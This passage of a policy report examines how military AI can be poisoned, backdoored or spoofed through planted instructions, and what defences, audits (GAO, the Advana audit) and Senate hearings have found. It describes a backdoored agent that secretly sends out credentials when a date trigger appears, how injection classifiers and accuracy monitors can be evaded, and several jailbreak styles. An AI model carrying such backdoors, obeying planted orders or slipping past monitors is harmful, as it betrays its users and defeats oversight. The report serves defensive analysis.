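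Reese and colleagues compared three repairs on image classifiers. The best scored 0.97, while deleting suspicious parameters scored 0.52. The best method had learned from 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection few buyers would have. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites slightly more hopeful tests, in which targeted latent adversarial training improved removal even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity and trains it to behave well anyway.

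Replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it if the buyer can get a clean copy. The buyer can check a downloaded model by comparing a hash of its files with the one the original developer published. The check should cover the model's code as well as its parameters, because an attacker can build a backdoor into the model's design. A match rules out tampering by a third party after publication, but any poison in the developer's own training data will affect both copies.

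### Defending what the model reads and sees

**Adversarial training** prepares a model for altered inputs by attacking it during training. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that

minimise the average over examples of [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner step finds the change δ, within the permitted size ε, that most increases the model's error, and the outer step adjusts the model to answer correctly despite it. For prompt injection, developers similarly train the model to ignore planted instructions. The newer models do better in injection tests, a sign that such training helps, but GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains suggest that it helps most against attacks like those used in training.

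An **injection classifier** is a second model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like a planted order. The vendor can update it without retraining the main model. But it is also a language model, so an attacker can try to word the order so that neither model recognises it as one. It also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 clean documents and an office processes 20,000 a day, staff will get about 20 false alarms daily and may start clicking past them. A false statement in a document contains no order, so the classifier has nothing to detect.

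**Separating trusted from untrusted text** can go further than putting markers around a document. In a stricter design, one model plans the work and sees only the user's request. Another model reads the documents, but it has no tools and can return only fixed kinds of values, such as a ship's name or a date. A hidden order to email the files is not one of these values, so it can't be passed to the planning model. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it can no longer change its plan in response to what it reads. The design also doesn't protect against a forged date.

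**Comparing independent sensors** addresses forgery better. A fabricated satellite picture of a burning base should disagree with radar data, a second satellite or a telephone call to the base. This works only if the same attack can't fool all the sensors. In *CDUPatch*, a single patch fooled both visible-light and infrared detectors.

Developers can also clean an input before the model sees it. A team in TrojAI blurred images because backdoor triggers in them tend to be fine, sharp patterns. But Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that puts its trigger in an image's broad, gradual variations, which blurring would mostly leave intact. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

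Certified defences aim to provide a mathematical guarantee against attack. In randomised smoothing, for example, a classifier labels many copies of an input with random noise added, and the majority label becomes the answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the input below a calculated size can alter that answer. The guarantee does not apply to larger changes, such as a printed patch that covers part of a vehicle, or to a forged picture whose contents the classifier identifies correctly.

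### What GARD produced and what SABER is testing

When DARPA launched its GARD programme, DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences protected only against specific, pre-defined attacks. GARD was supposed to find defences that would hold against whole classes of attack, and a theory to explain why. The products listed on the programme's page, DARPA's *GARD*, are mostly equipment for testing defences:

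- Armory, a virtual testbed in which, as DARPA (2021) explained, researchers run their defences against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the results hold;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, which covers poisoning and the extraction of data as well as altered inputs;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in the real world;
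- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each representing a common idea for a defence.

Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical patches, and that the Pentagon's CDAO had received some of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The article gives no success rates. DARPA requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

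GARD tested most of its ideas in laboratories, where the attacker has ideal conditions. Its successor, SABER, tests attacks in the field. DARPA's *SABER* page says nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remain "largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase with four experiments.

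According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least a week. The red team may combine hacking, electronic warfare and physical objects such as patches, as long as the attack affects the AI. It must consider several sensors at once, such as cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) on a ground vehicle, or ordinary and thermal cameras on an aircraft. The organisers will vary how much the attackers know, from full access to almost none, which should show how far results like Woo and Lee's depend on access to the detector's internals. They will also test poisoned data pipelines, though they do not promise that the defenders will retrain on the poisoned data.

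SABER does not cover language models or other foundation models, so it will not test anything like GenAI.mil. It also assesses weaknesses and does not develop defences, although its red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million (Kitware, 2026). The company promises techniques "to protect against" attacks, but the work it describes is mainly developing physical attacks and evaluation tools. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a SABER contract of nearly the same value that runs until the end of January 2028. The main results may therefore be more than a year away, and the public may not see many of them, because the programme is classified at the Secret level and DARPA must approve any publication.

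### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Since no defence on the model itself is reliable, the surrounding software has to limit the damage when one fails. One way to do this is **least privilege**, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. An enemy can steal files through the port analyst's assistant only if the assistant reads a planted text, has access to secret files, and can send them out, so removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. An assistant that reads captured laptops could therefore run without email, and one that sends email could be barred from reading outside documents.

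The restrictions have to be in ordinary software, because a model that an enemy has redirected may not follow a written rule. They also make an assistant less useful, and people tend to ask for one that can search every shared folder rather than only three. The NSA and its partners add that AI output should generally have the same classification as the data that went in, which should stop a summary of secret files from circulating as an ordinary document.

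Access limits also work against poisoned models. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger was a system date in 2026. When the date matched, the agent gave its normal answer but also sent login credentials to an outsider. Cleaning the input would not have helped, because no one would think to remove the date without knowing it was the trigger. A guard that checks each tool call can work without information about the trigger or the training data, because it only has to detect that a request for a summary doesn't call for sending out credentials. It would be less likely to catch an action that looks normal for the task, such as a search that leaves out one ship.

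**Human approval** is most useful for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending data outside the network, running a downloaded program or issuing an intelligence report. The person must see the exact action and its destination, not the agent's description, which may be false. Approval loses its value when it is required too often, because somebody who gets 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

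**Logs** help investigators tell an attack from an error. They should record the model version, the user's question, the documents retrieved and each action taken, and be stored where the agent cannot change them. As a rule of thumb for monitoring, NSA and its partners say that a slow decline in accuracy suggests the world has changed since training, while an abrupt one suggests an attack. The rule fails for backdoors, because accuracy stays normal until the trigger appears, and an enemy could also evade it by making changes slowly.

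**Isolation** limits how far a failure spreads. If an agent runs code on a temporary machine with no connection to anything else, a malicious download has nothing to steal and is erased with the machine when the task ends.

**A fallback procedure** lets a unit switch off a suspect model without stopping work. It might be a model from another vendor, an older program or a manual method. Staff need to practise the manual method, since those who have not planned a supply run by hand for two years will struggle to do it during an attack.

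### What a classified network keeps out

A classified network has no direct connection to the public internet, so a model running on it cannot retrieve a fresh Pravda article through live search, an enemy cannot send the model questions, and stolen files have no direct route out. This makes a classified network one of the strongest defences against attacks that depend on any of these routes.

Isolating a model on a secret network does much less against anything introduced before the move. The model keeps whatever it learned from its pretraining and fine-tuning data, because moving its files changes none of its parameters. A backdoor can activate there without any message from the enemy if its trigger occurs naturally, as the date does in *SilentCall* or the file paths do in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. A command to contact the attacker's server would fail, but one that altered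 an assessment or deleted files could still work.

Intelligence networks also constantly import outside material, such as files from captured laptops, intercepted messages and open-source reports, and any instructions hidden in it come in too. Software at the boundary can scan for viruses and strip invisible text, but it cannot remove plausible false claims.

Isolation also slows updates. A vendor can make a public model more resistant to injection within weeks, but the copy on a closed network keeps its old weaknesses until someone approves and installs the new version.

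### What a buyer can verify

A buyer who cannot see the training data has to ask for promises about it. NSA and its partners advise requiring the developer of a foundation model (a large general model that others build on) to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. A vendor could sign this honestly and still deliver a model with a backdoor that nobody has found. The agencies also want vendors to describe their filtering and supply evidence that it works, ideally test results. This evidence is more useful than the certification because a buyer can ask how many planted documents the filter caught, who planted them, and whether those people knew how the filter worked.

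If the vendor delivers the model's files, the buyer can use hashes and signatures to confirm that they are the right ones, and can run a backdoor scanner, although scanners raise false alarms. The buyer can do neither if the model runs on the vendor's servers, as commercial products usually do. The contract can still require the vendor to name the exact version in use and announce changes, so that the buyer knows whether its test results still apply. It could also let an independent laboratory examine the model's parameters and samples of the training data under a confidentiality agreement.

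Testing a model only by asking it questions can measure common errors, political slant and resistance to injection on the buyer's own tasks, but it cannot rule out a backdoor. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token triggers. At a million questions a second, trying each one once would take about 32 years, and the tester would still have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared.

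## What have official reviews found?

In the United States, two bodies do much of the oversight of military buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General audits the department from inside. Both publish their recommendations with the department's replies, but neither can force it to comply.

Two of the GAO publications below describe attacks on generative models. The other reviews concern staffing, purchasing, testing and data controls, which affect how easily an attack could succeed or go unnoticed. None of the reviewers tried to poison or spoof a military model.

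### GAO on poisoning and misuse

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2024, explains how companies train and release generative models. GAO's staff interviewed developers and experts and read companies' published documents about their models, but did not look at the Pentagon's systems.

Official reviewers concluded that models trained on public web data are especially susceptible to poisoning, and that an attack could be "as simple as purchasing a small fraction of expired domains". Poisoned data is hard to find because there is too much data to inspect and the changes can be subtle. The defences they list include data cleaning, access controls, monitoring, and a way for anyone who downloads a dataset to verify the web addresses in it.

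GAO's account agrees with the research but adds little to it, because its explanation of poisoning draws on NIST. The expired-domain attack is the one Carlini and colleagues had already priced at $60. Citing GAO, NIST and Carlini as three separate warnings therefore largely repeats the same evidence.

In interviews with GAO, the developers said that much of their training data was public information from the internet, but they called the data proprietary and gave few other details. GAO therefore could not judge whether their methods of selecting data worked. One expert said that developers had become less open about training data over time. GAO thus learned little more about the data than a military customer knows, although a customer with a large contract may be able to demand details that GAO, which was only gathering information, could not.

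GAO also mentions a tool designed to protect copyrights by poisoning training data. A developer who finds poisoned data therefore cannot assume a hostile state put it there.

The report is less useful on spoofing. It describes prompt injection as something a user types to get around a model's safeguards, and leaves out instructions that a third party has hidden in a document.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short explainer, came out six days after GenAI.mil opened. Its most quotable line is that "no current generative AI systems are immune to such misuse", even with safeguards in place. Misuse here means making a system produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or carry out other instructions that defy its safeguards. The main examples again involve an attacker who talks to the model directly:

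- asking it to play a character who has no rules;
- leading it towards a forbidden answer in small, harmless-looking steps;
- using two or more AI systems to reword a request until one version gets through.

None of these examples involves poisoned training data, so the statement about immunity is not a finding about poisoning. It is also a weak claim, because a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts lacks immunity just as one that fails every time does, though the second poses a much greater risk to a headquarters.

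GAO says generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. This explanation also applies to spoofing, where a model may follow an instruction in a captured file. GAO adds that developers' incentives favour performance over security. It makes no recommendations in the explainer, but asks policymakers what federal agencies should do about malicious use as they build generative AI into their IT systems.

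### The responsible-AI programme

GAO's most recent review of the Pentagon's own controls, also with the main title *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had asked GAO to examine how the department carries out and oversees its guidance on responsible AI, which the department describes as safe, trustworthy, lawful and in keeping with its ethical principles. The department expects this approach to speed up adoption because troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is mainly responsible for the work.

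In 2022 the department published a plan with 64 efforts to put these principles into practice. Military Times reports that 29 of them (45%) were still incomplete in April 2026. That count weights every effort equally, so it does not show how much of the important work is unfinished.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was allowed to employ ten people but had only three in February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the division. The division is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the guidance, but it does not have to supervise each system, because other parts of the department build and run them. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

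The division also runs a working council where parts of the department discuss problems with responsible AI. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they ran into problems during the gap that closer collaboration could have eased. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council could resolve problems such as offices interpreting the guidance differently.

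GAO also surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets of responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives some of the less reassuring answers:

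- six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment;
- four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets;
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

It may be a good sign that six teams had identified risks, since teams that look for risks usually find some. The answer about monitoring is more worrying, because the NSA and its partners treat an abrupt fall in accuracy as a possible sign of attack, and no one will notice the fall unless someone is measuring accuracy.

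The result of three officials out of ten also comes from a very small sample. If GAO had picked the ten projects at random, the result would be compatible with a true share between 7% and 65% at the 95% confidence level. GAO did not pick them at random, so even that range doesn't apply to the department as a whole. Some projects were at an early stage, and their officials may not have known yet. The guidance they were asked about is also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

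GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter defining its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the CDAO deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including defining which organisations are responsible for each part of its collaboration on AI, and putting someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and setting a timeline for doing so. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. This would matter after a suspected attack, when the department would have to find people who could examine a model quickly.

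The DoD Office of Inspector General found similar confusion in an evaluation published in November 2024. It reported that the CDAO was late with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. As a result, other offices did not clearly understand the CDAO's role, and the lack of a policy caused confusion between the CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer. If somebody tampered with a model, each office might assume that the other was investigating.

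The department has acted on at least one recommendation from GAO's 2022 review of its AI strategy. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented because the CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023 that covered data, governance, performance and monitoring.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the broadest objection to this kind of criticism, saying in a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument against long approval processes but a weak one against these two recommendations. Writing a charter for a council and adding a few specialists would hardly delay a portal that is already open, and the specialists might help project teams finish sooner.

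### Buying and testing AI

Much of what a buyer can find out about a model depends on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases, four of them by the Department of Defense and the rest by three other agencies. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. The sample was not meant to represent all federal purchases, and every agreement in it predated GenAI.mil.

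GAO found that agencies sometimes bought AI as a finished product and sometimes as a service, in which the vendor keeps supplying the capability and its outputs. Companies had also introduced AI tools to agencies that had not set any specific requirements for them. Buying a service could make tampering harder to rule out, because the customer may never receive the model's files to check. A lack of requirements could have the same effect, because the agency may not have asked for any security tests.

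The main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. White House guidance of April 2025 tells agencies to share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository, but officials said they were not ready to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect it. (ExecutiveGov's article claims that the policies "bar" agencies from collecting lessons, which is a much stronger statement than GAO made.)

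GAO says agencies are therefore missing chances to copy good contract terms on data rights or testing. If one office persuaded a vendor to explain how it filters training data, another office could ask for the same clause only if it knew the clause existed. GAO recommended that all four agencies require their officials to collect such lessons, and they all agreed.

As background, GAO's report also mentions a concern among members of Congress and others that vendors may train models on flawed data. This is not a finding that any of the 13 purchases involved such data, and data can be flawed without an attacker's involvement.

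A less closely related GAO report, from December 2025, covers the testing of new weapons. According to MeriTalk, GAO compared the department's testing policies with the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, collect feedback from users and use digital twins (computer models of a product used to test it). The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of this approach, but its policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not.

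GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was for the Navy to require that test plans formalise continuous feedback from users. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators and testers. GAO still considers all 13 valid.

These recommendations are meant to deliver weapons faster, and MeriTalk's account does not mention attacks on AI. Repeated testing would do little against a backdoor, but it could still help against spoofing, because a vendor may update a model several times a year and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

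### The Advana audit

The most detailed public evidence on the Pentagon's data comes from the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The repository, known as Advana, gathers logistics, readiness, finance and other data so that staff across the department can search and analyse it. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) of data from 437 systems belonging to at least 55 organisations.

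Advana matters for generative AI because the Department of War is rebuilding it to supply data to new tools. Its memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) splits the work among three programmes. One will help organisations connect their own agents and other applications to the new War Data Platform. An altered record in such a platform could spoof an agent that fetches it, or poison a model fine-tuned on it.

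The auditors worked from July 2024 to November 2025. They wanted to know whether the CDAO's office had effective controls over the connections that bring data into Advana. They left out 50 financial systems, which outside accountants audit every year, and concentrated on the other 387. They read policies and agreements, interviewed staff, watched how the office handled errors, and examined the connections to three systems more closely. They tested 20 controls from NIST's catalogue of security measures and found these main weaknesses:

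- **Agreements.** The office had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems (20%). These agreements record what data a system will send, how to protect it and who is responsible for it. Another system, the Global Decision Support System, had been connected since November 2021 but got its agreement only in October 2024, during the audit.
- **Privileged access.** Twenty-nine people could change the settings of a connection or affect how it processed data. For 26 of them, the form on file did not properly support that access. Most of the 26 forms lacked a required signature, and five supported only ordinary access. Fourteen contractors had forms with expired dates, one of them from May 2019.
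- **Ordinary accounts.** Advana closed an account automatically after 180 days without use, but the policy did not include regular reviews of who still needed access. Someone who had changed jobs could keep an account open by logging in from time to time.
- **Validation checks.** Advana did not automatically check that incoming data had an acceptable format, length and range of values, although the CDAO had such checks for financial systems.
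- **Error notices.** When a transfer failed, the owner of the source system received an automatic notice only after signing up for one. Nobody had actively told the owners how to do so, and at least one system was not getting the notices.

The auditors rated 15 of the 20 controls as effective and five as ineffective. Ten of the 15 only require an organisation to establish policies and procedures. The five failures concern what happened in practice, including how the office managed accounts, checked data and handled errors. The test was also easier than it might have been, because the department had allowed Advana to keep using a 2013 version of NIST's catalogue. The 2020 version adds eight controls that affect such connections.

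The auditors did not look for altered data and did not find any. They checked neither the accuracy of records in the source systems nor what Advana produced from them. They found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data, though these included its use in decisions about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks.

### Why accuracy controls matter against tampering

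The auditors were mainly concerned with mistakes. They came closest to discussing attacks when they warned that people who keep privileged access they no longer need increase the risk of "unauthorized access or data manipulation". Controls that catch mistakes can also obstruct an attacker, though some do so better than others.

An enemy who wants an AI tool to order too few fuel pumps for an air base might obtain the password of a contractor who left two years ago. If the office did not close the account when the contract ended, the enemy could use it to change the number of pumps listed as needed from 40 to 14. A validation check would reject a negative number or a word, but it would accept 14. Comparing the file in Advana with the original would expose the change, unless the enemy had altered the original too. Investigators could find out whom to call from the agreement with the source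 system.

Ordinary errors also make an attack harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, a platform receives a million records a day, 1% of them contain honest mistakes, and an enemy alters another 100. Even if staff found all 10,100 wrong records, only about one in 100 would be the enemy's work, and staff would probably treat them all as mistakes. If better controls reduced the honest mistakes to 100 a day, half of the wrong records would be the enemy's, and a pattern among them would be much easier to see.

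### How the department replied

The Inspector General made 12 recommendations. In its letter, the department accepted seven, one of them only in principle, and rejected four. Its reply to the remaining one is redacted in the public version. The auditors counted only two as resolved because they found that the department had answered the other accepted recommendations only partly or not at all. Most accounts, however, say that the department agreed with only two; MeriTalk, for example, reports that it did not agree with the other ten.

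The four rejections are more revealing than the count:

| What the auditors wanted | The department's objection | The auditors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the 78 systems that lack one | It wants fewer agreements, and only for systems with unusual data-sharing or governance requirements | Changing internal guidance does not remove the NIST requirement |
| Validation checks on incoming data | The right checks differ for each connection, so the user who builds the connection should add them | The platform's owner must make sure that checks are in place |
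| Automatic error notices to the owners of source systems | Notices already go to the people who manage each connection, and they should inform the owners | The owners have to correct the errors, so they need to know directly |
| A banner warning that data may be inaccurate or incomplete | Checking the quality of source data is beyond Advana's scope | The banner would only warn users, who may not know about the problem |

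The department sees Advana as a set of tools that people across the organisation can use to find, connect and process data, not as a curated collection whose contents it guarantees. This is a reasonable objection to central validation checks, because an office that runs a platform for hundreds of systems cannot know the normal range of every value, and the data's owners know it much better.

The audit partly supports this view. The auditors examined three systems closely, and users of each had built their own checks. But the auditors chose those three partly by how many records the systems held and how often people used them, so the other 384 may have had less attention. If each user is responsible for checks, someone still has to find out which users have added them.

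The department objected to the access findings, writing that the forms were four years old and did not reflect its current procedures. Those procedures may well be better, but the auditors' complaint was that people still held privileged access in 2025 on the basis of the old forms. The auditors had not checked whether anyone had extended the 14 contractors' access, and they conceded that some of the contractors might still have needed it.

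The department also argued that people build most connections by writing ordinary code, which does not require privileged access, and that it could not review everyone who can do this. It put their number in the low 10,000s, and thinks NIST had only a dozen or so people in mind. The auditors replied that they were asking only about the 29 privileged users. That answers the objection, but the larger number is also a concern, because an enemy who wants to feed false data into Advana may not need any of the 29 accounts if thousands of ordinary users can build a connection.

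When it rejected the banner, the department wrote that all its major data sources contain inaccurate or incomplete data. This is probably true of any large organisation. It also means that users can easily explain a strange record as an ordinary error, and that an AI agent may read the record without a warning. A banner would be easy to add, but a person who saw it on every page would soon ignore it, and an agent would need the warning in the data itself.

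CDAO officials told the auditors that the controls were missing because they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to all of a system as large and complicated as Advana, and because the office had staff shortages and high turnover. The auditors answered that the rules allow no exceptions for size, but that the office could formally record which controls it had decided not to apply and accept the risk. The department agreed to this recommendation, but its reply covered only connections that users build and control, while the auditors had asked about permanent links between systems. The auditors therefore left the recommendation open and asked for a fuller answer by 8 June 2026.

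### Reviews outside the United States

Other official bodies have addressed attacks on AI more directly than these audits did, but without inspecting a particular force's controls. British, Australian and New Zealand agencies signed the NSA's May 2025 guidance to organisations on data security. The RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office and the Atlantic Council's study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist used imagined scenarios to consider how attacks might affect deterrence and future wars. Such research can show which controls a force needs, but an auditor has to check whether they are in place, as the Inspector General's staff did when they compared 387 systems with the agreements on file.

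The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* is closer to GAO's review of responsible AI. The ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers published it in October 2025 to describe the ministry's policy, its progress since 2024 and how it is putting the policy into practice. The ministry was reporting on itself, whereas auditors from outside the CDAO's office reviewed Advana and judged only two of the department's seven acceptances adequate.

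## What have legislatures heard, and what have they required?

Congress can order the Pentagon to change its practices, which auditors can only recommend. Senators heard a public warning about data poisoning on 19 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee questioned three outside experts.

### The 2023 hearing

Two of the three witnesses at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) worked for companies with products to sell. Josh Lospinoso was chief executive of Shift5, which sells tools for collecting data from weapon systems and checking it for signs of a cyber attack. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. The third, Jason Matheny, headed RAND, which is a non-profit but manages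 research centres that the Pentagon and other departments fund.

Joe Manchin, who chaired the subcommittee, asked what Congress could do about AI that it had failed to do about the internet. Lospinoso answered that engineers had built the internet to share information and only later thought about security. He warned that AI faced data poisoning, which he called "a huge problem", and adversarial attacks, such as a few dots on a stop sign that make a self-driving car detect a green light. He wanted developers to deal with both before anyone deployed the models widely, but gave no example of an attack on a military system.

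In his written statement, *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso*, Lospinoso mentions neither data poisoning nor spoofing. He argues that most major weapon systems are not ready for AI because the department does not collect their data, and that only AI can protect them from hackers. He asked Congress to pay for technology that industry already had, which would benefit his company, Shift5. He warned about poisoning in reply to a question, and the warning did less for Shift5, so it is probably closer to a disinterested technical opinion.

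Matheny was more worried about theft. He feared that enemies would use AI to develop cyber and biological weapons, most likely with models stolen from American companies or built with American chips. He wanted the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers to require cybersecurity measures that would make theft harder. Stealing a model can make a later attack on the original easier, because a thief with a copy of the parameters can test planted instructions or altered pictures in private until one works.

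Manchin's biggest fear was forgery, with AI making people appear to say things they had never said, or a country appear to declare a war that never happened. Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called AI "a new attack surface" and asked how companies protect their data and algorithms, but got only general answers.

Sankar said that nobody could trust a model without understanding the data that went into it, and the best way to learn its weaknesses was to have a red team try to break it. But he wanted the military to give AI to its users at "the earliest possible moment" and improve it as they used it. Lospinoso wanted the security work done first. Sankar's method should reveal common failures quickly, because many users will run into them, but it would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor.

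Lospinoso and Matheny both wanted the United States to consider using such attacks. Matheny wanted federally funded research into how to "break other countries' models" with adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour. He also spoke of using "the tricks that we are seeing used against us", which implies that somebody had observed such attacks, but he did not name one. Lospinoso suggested that poisoning might degrade China's social scoring and its intelligence apparatus. Conti later proposed restricting such operations to military systems, whereas social scoring is largely civilian.

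### The 2025 hearing

Manchin had also invited Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, but it could not attend because of a scheduling conflict. Its head of public sector work, Dan Tadross, testified two years later, on 25 March 2025, when Rounds was chairman. The other witnesses at that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), were David Ferris of Cohere, which builds language models for governments and companies, and Jim Mitre of RAND.

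Most of the testimony was about speed. Tadross said that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on data labelling in the previous year, against less than $100 million in the United States. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt an "implementation-first mindset" and field AI agents that do much of a military staff's routine work under human supervision. Scale sells data labelling and was already building such a system for two US commands, so it stood to gain from more spending on either. Ferris suggested letting officers exceed the usual $250,000 limit when they buy AI without a competition. This would help companies like Cohere win contracts faster, but would also leave more purchases to junior officials who may not know which security tests to ask for.

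None of the three mentioned poisoning or prompt injection in the open session, though some of their proposals would affect an attacker's chances. Tadross complained that the military deletes the chat logs from its exercises, which he wanted to use to train and test agents. The logs would be useful because they show how staffs really work. But any participant could have planted malicious text in them, so someone would need to check them before training.

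He was also proud of a programme in St. Louis that trains people from outside defence, some from fast-food jobs, to label satellite and radar images. Some trainees later get security clearances. Nobody asked how Scale would detect a labeller who made deliberate mistakes, although a small number of bad examples does the most damage in fine-tuning data.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked about tests and guardrails. Tadross and Ferris both said that public benchmarks can mislead. Tadross said the questions are often in models' training data, so Scale was building private tests with the Pentagon's CDAO. These measure ordinary performance more accurately. Ferris came closest to discussing poisoning when he said that buyers need a clear view of "data lineage", meaning where a model's data came from. Mitre, who spoke mainly about the possible arrival of human-level AI, warned that greater dependence on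 AI could create new vulnerabilities and suggested that some systems might need kill switches.

The senators had just come from a closed session with Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO, and may have discussed attacks there.

### The 2026 hearing

On 24 March 2026 the subcommittee heard from two officials instead of vendors. Kirsten Davies was the department's chief information officer. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton ran both the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates the military's networks, and the command that defends them. They had no commercial interest, but they were defending their own organisations' work. They testified about networks in general in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026).

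Nobody in the open session mentioned GenAI.mil, which had been open for three and a half months, or referred to data poisoning or prompt injection by name. Rosen came close, asking how the department keeps the data behind its AI free from corruption and "malicious manipulation" while using commercial products. Davies cited a handbook on AI cybersecurity risk that her office had published in July 2025. She said the department had strong guardrails, assessed risks regularly, and looked at models' weights (their parameters) and at hallucinations. She did not say who inspects training data, what tests a model must pass, or whether anyone had tried to attack one. The open session ended immediately afterwards because the senators had to vote, and a classified session followed.

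Discussion of Anthropic took up roughly four times as much of the transcript. Jack Reed, the full committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk without sending Congress the explanation the law requires, including which milder measures it had considered. Davies said the department had followed the rules, but she declined to discuss the details during a lawsuit. She had signed a memo on 6 March that gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. When Reed asked whether the military was using Claude in operations against Iran, she confirmed that it was in use.

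Reed found it odd to keep using a product that the department had called a risk. Davies replied that the department would not interfere with troops' success, and that it had arranged its data so that different companies' models could work with it. If so, switching from a poisoned model should be easier, but 180 days would be a very long time to keep using one. Davies did not know of any estimate of the replacement's cost.

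Rosen also asked about software approval. Programs need an "authority to operate" before they can run on the department's networks, and Davies wanted offices to accept one another's test results instead of repeating the work. Rosen warned that moving fast without proper audits could create vulnerabilities. Davies said that automated code scanning and code reviews would speed up the process and support constant checks for risk. Rosen added that bad code could spread across the system before anybody caught it, and Davies agreed. Code scanning would not find a backdoor in a model's parameters, because there is no suspicious line of code to detect. An approval that is sound for one office can also mislead another, because a model that resists planted instructions in travel forms may still follow one in a captured file.

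Rounds asked whether American forces could make an enemy see things on its systems "that maybe aren't even there". Stanton said the techniques developed for offensive cyber operations included manipulating data to get inside an adversary's decision cycle. He was not talking about AI in particular, but the same false data would reach both an enemy's officers and any decision-support model they used.

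### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress sets military policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act. Because the Act almost always passes, members attach other measures to it, and Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT has passed this way. The Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, nine days after GenAI.mil opened. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the Act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the department to write standards for using AI.

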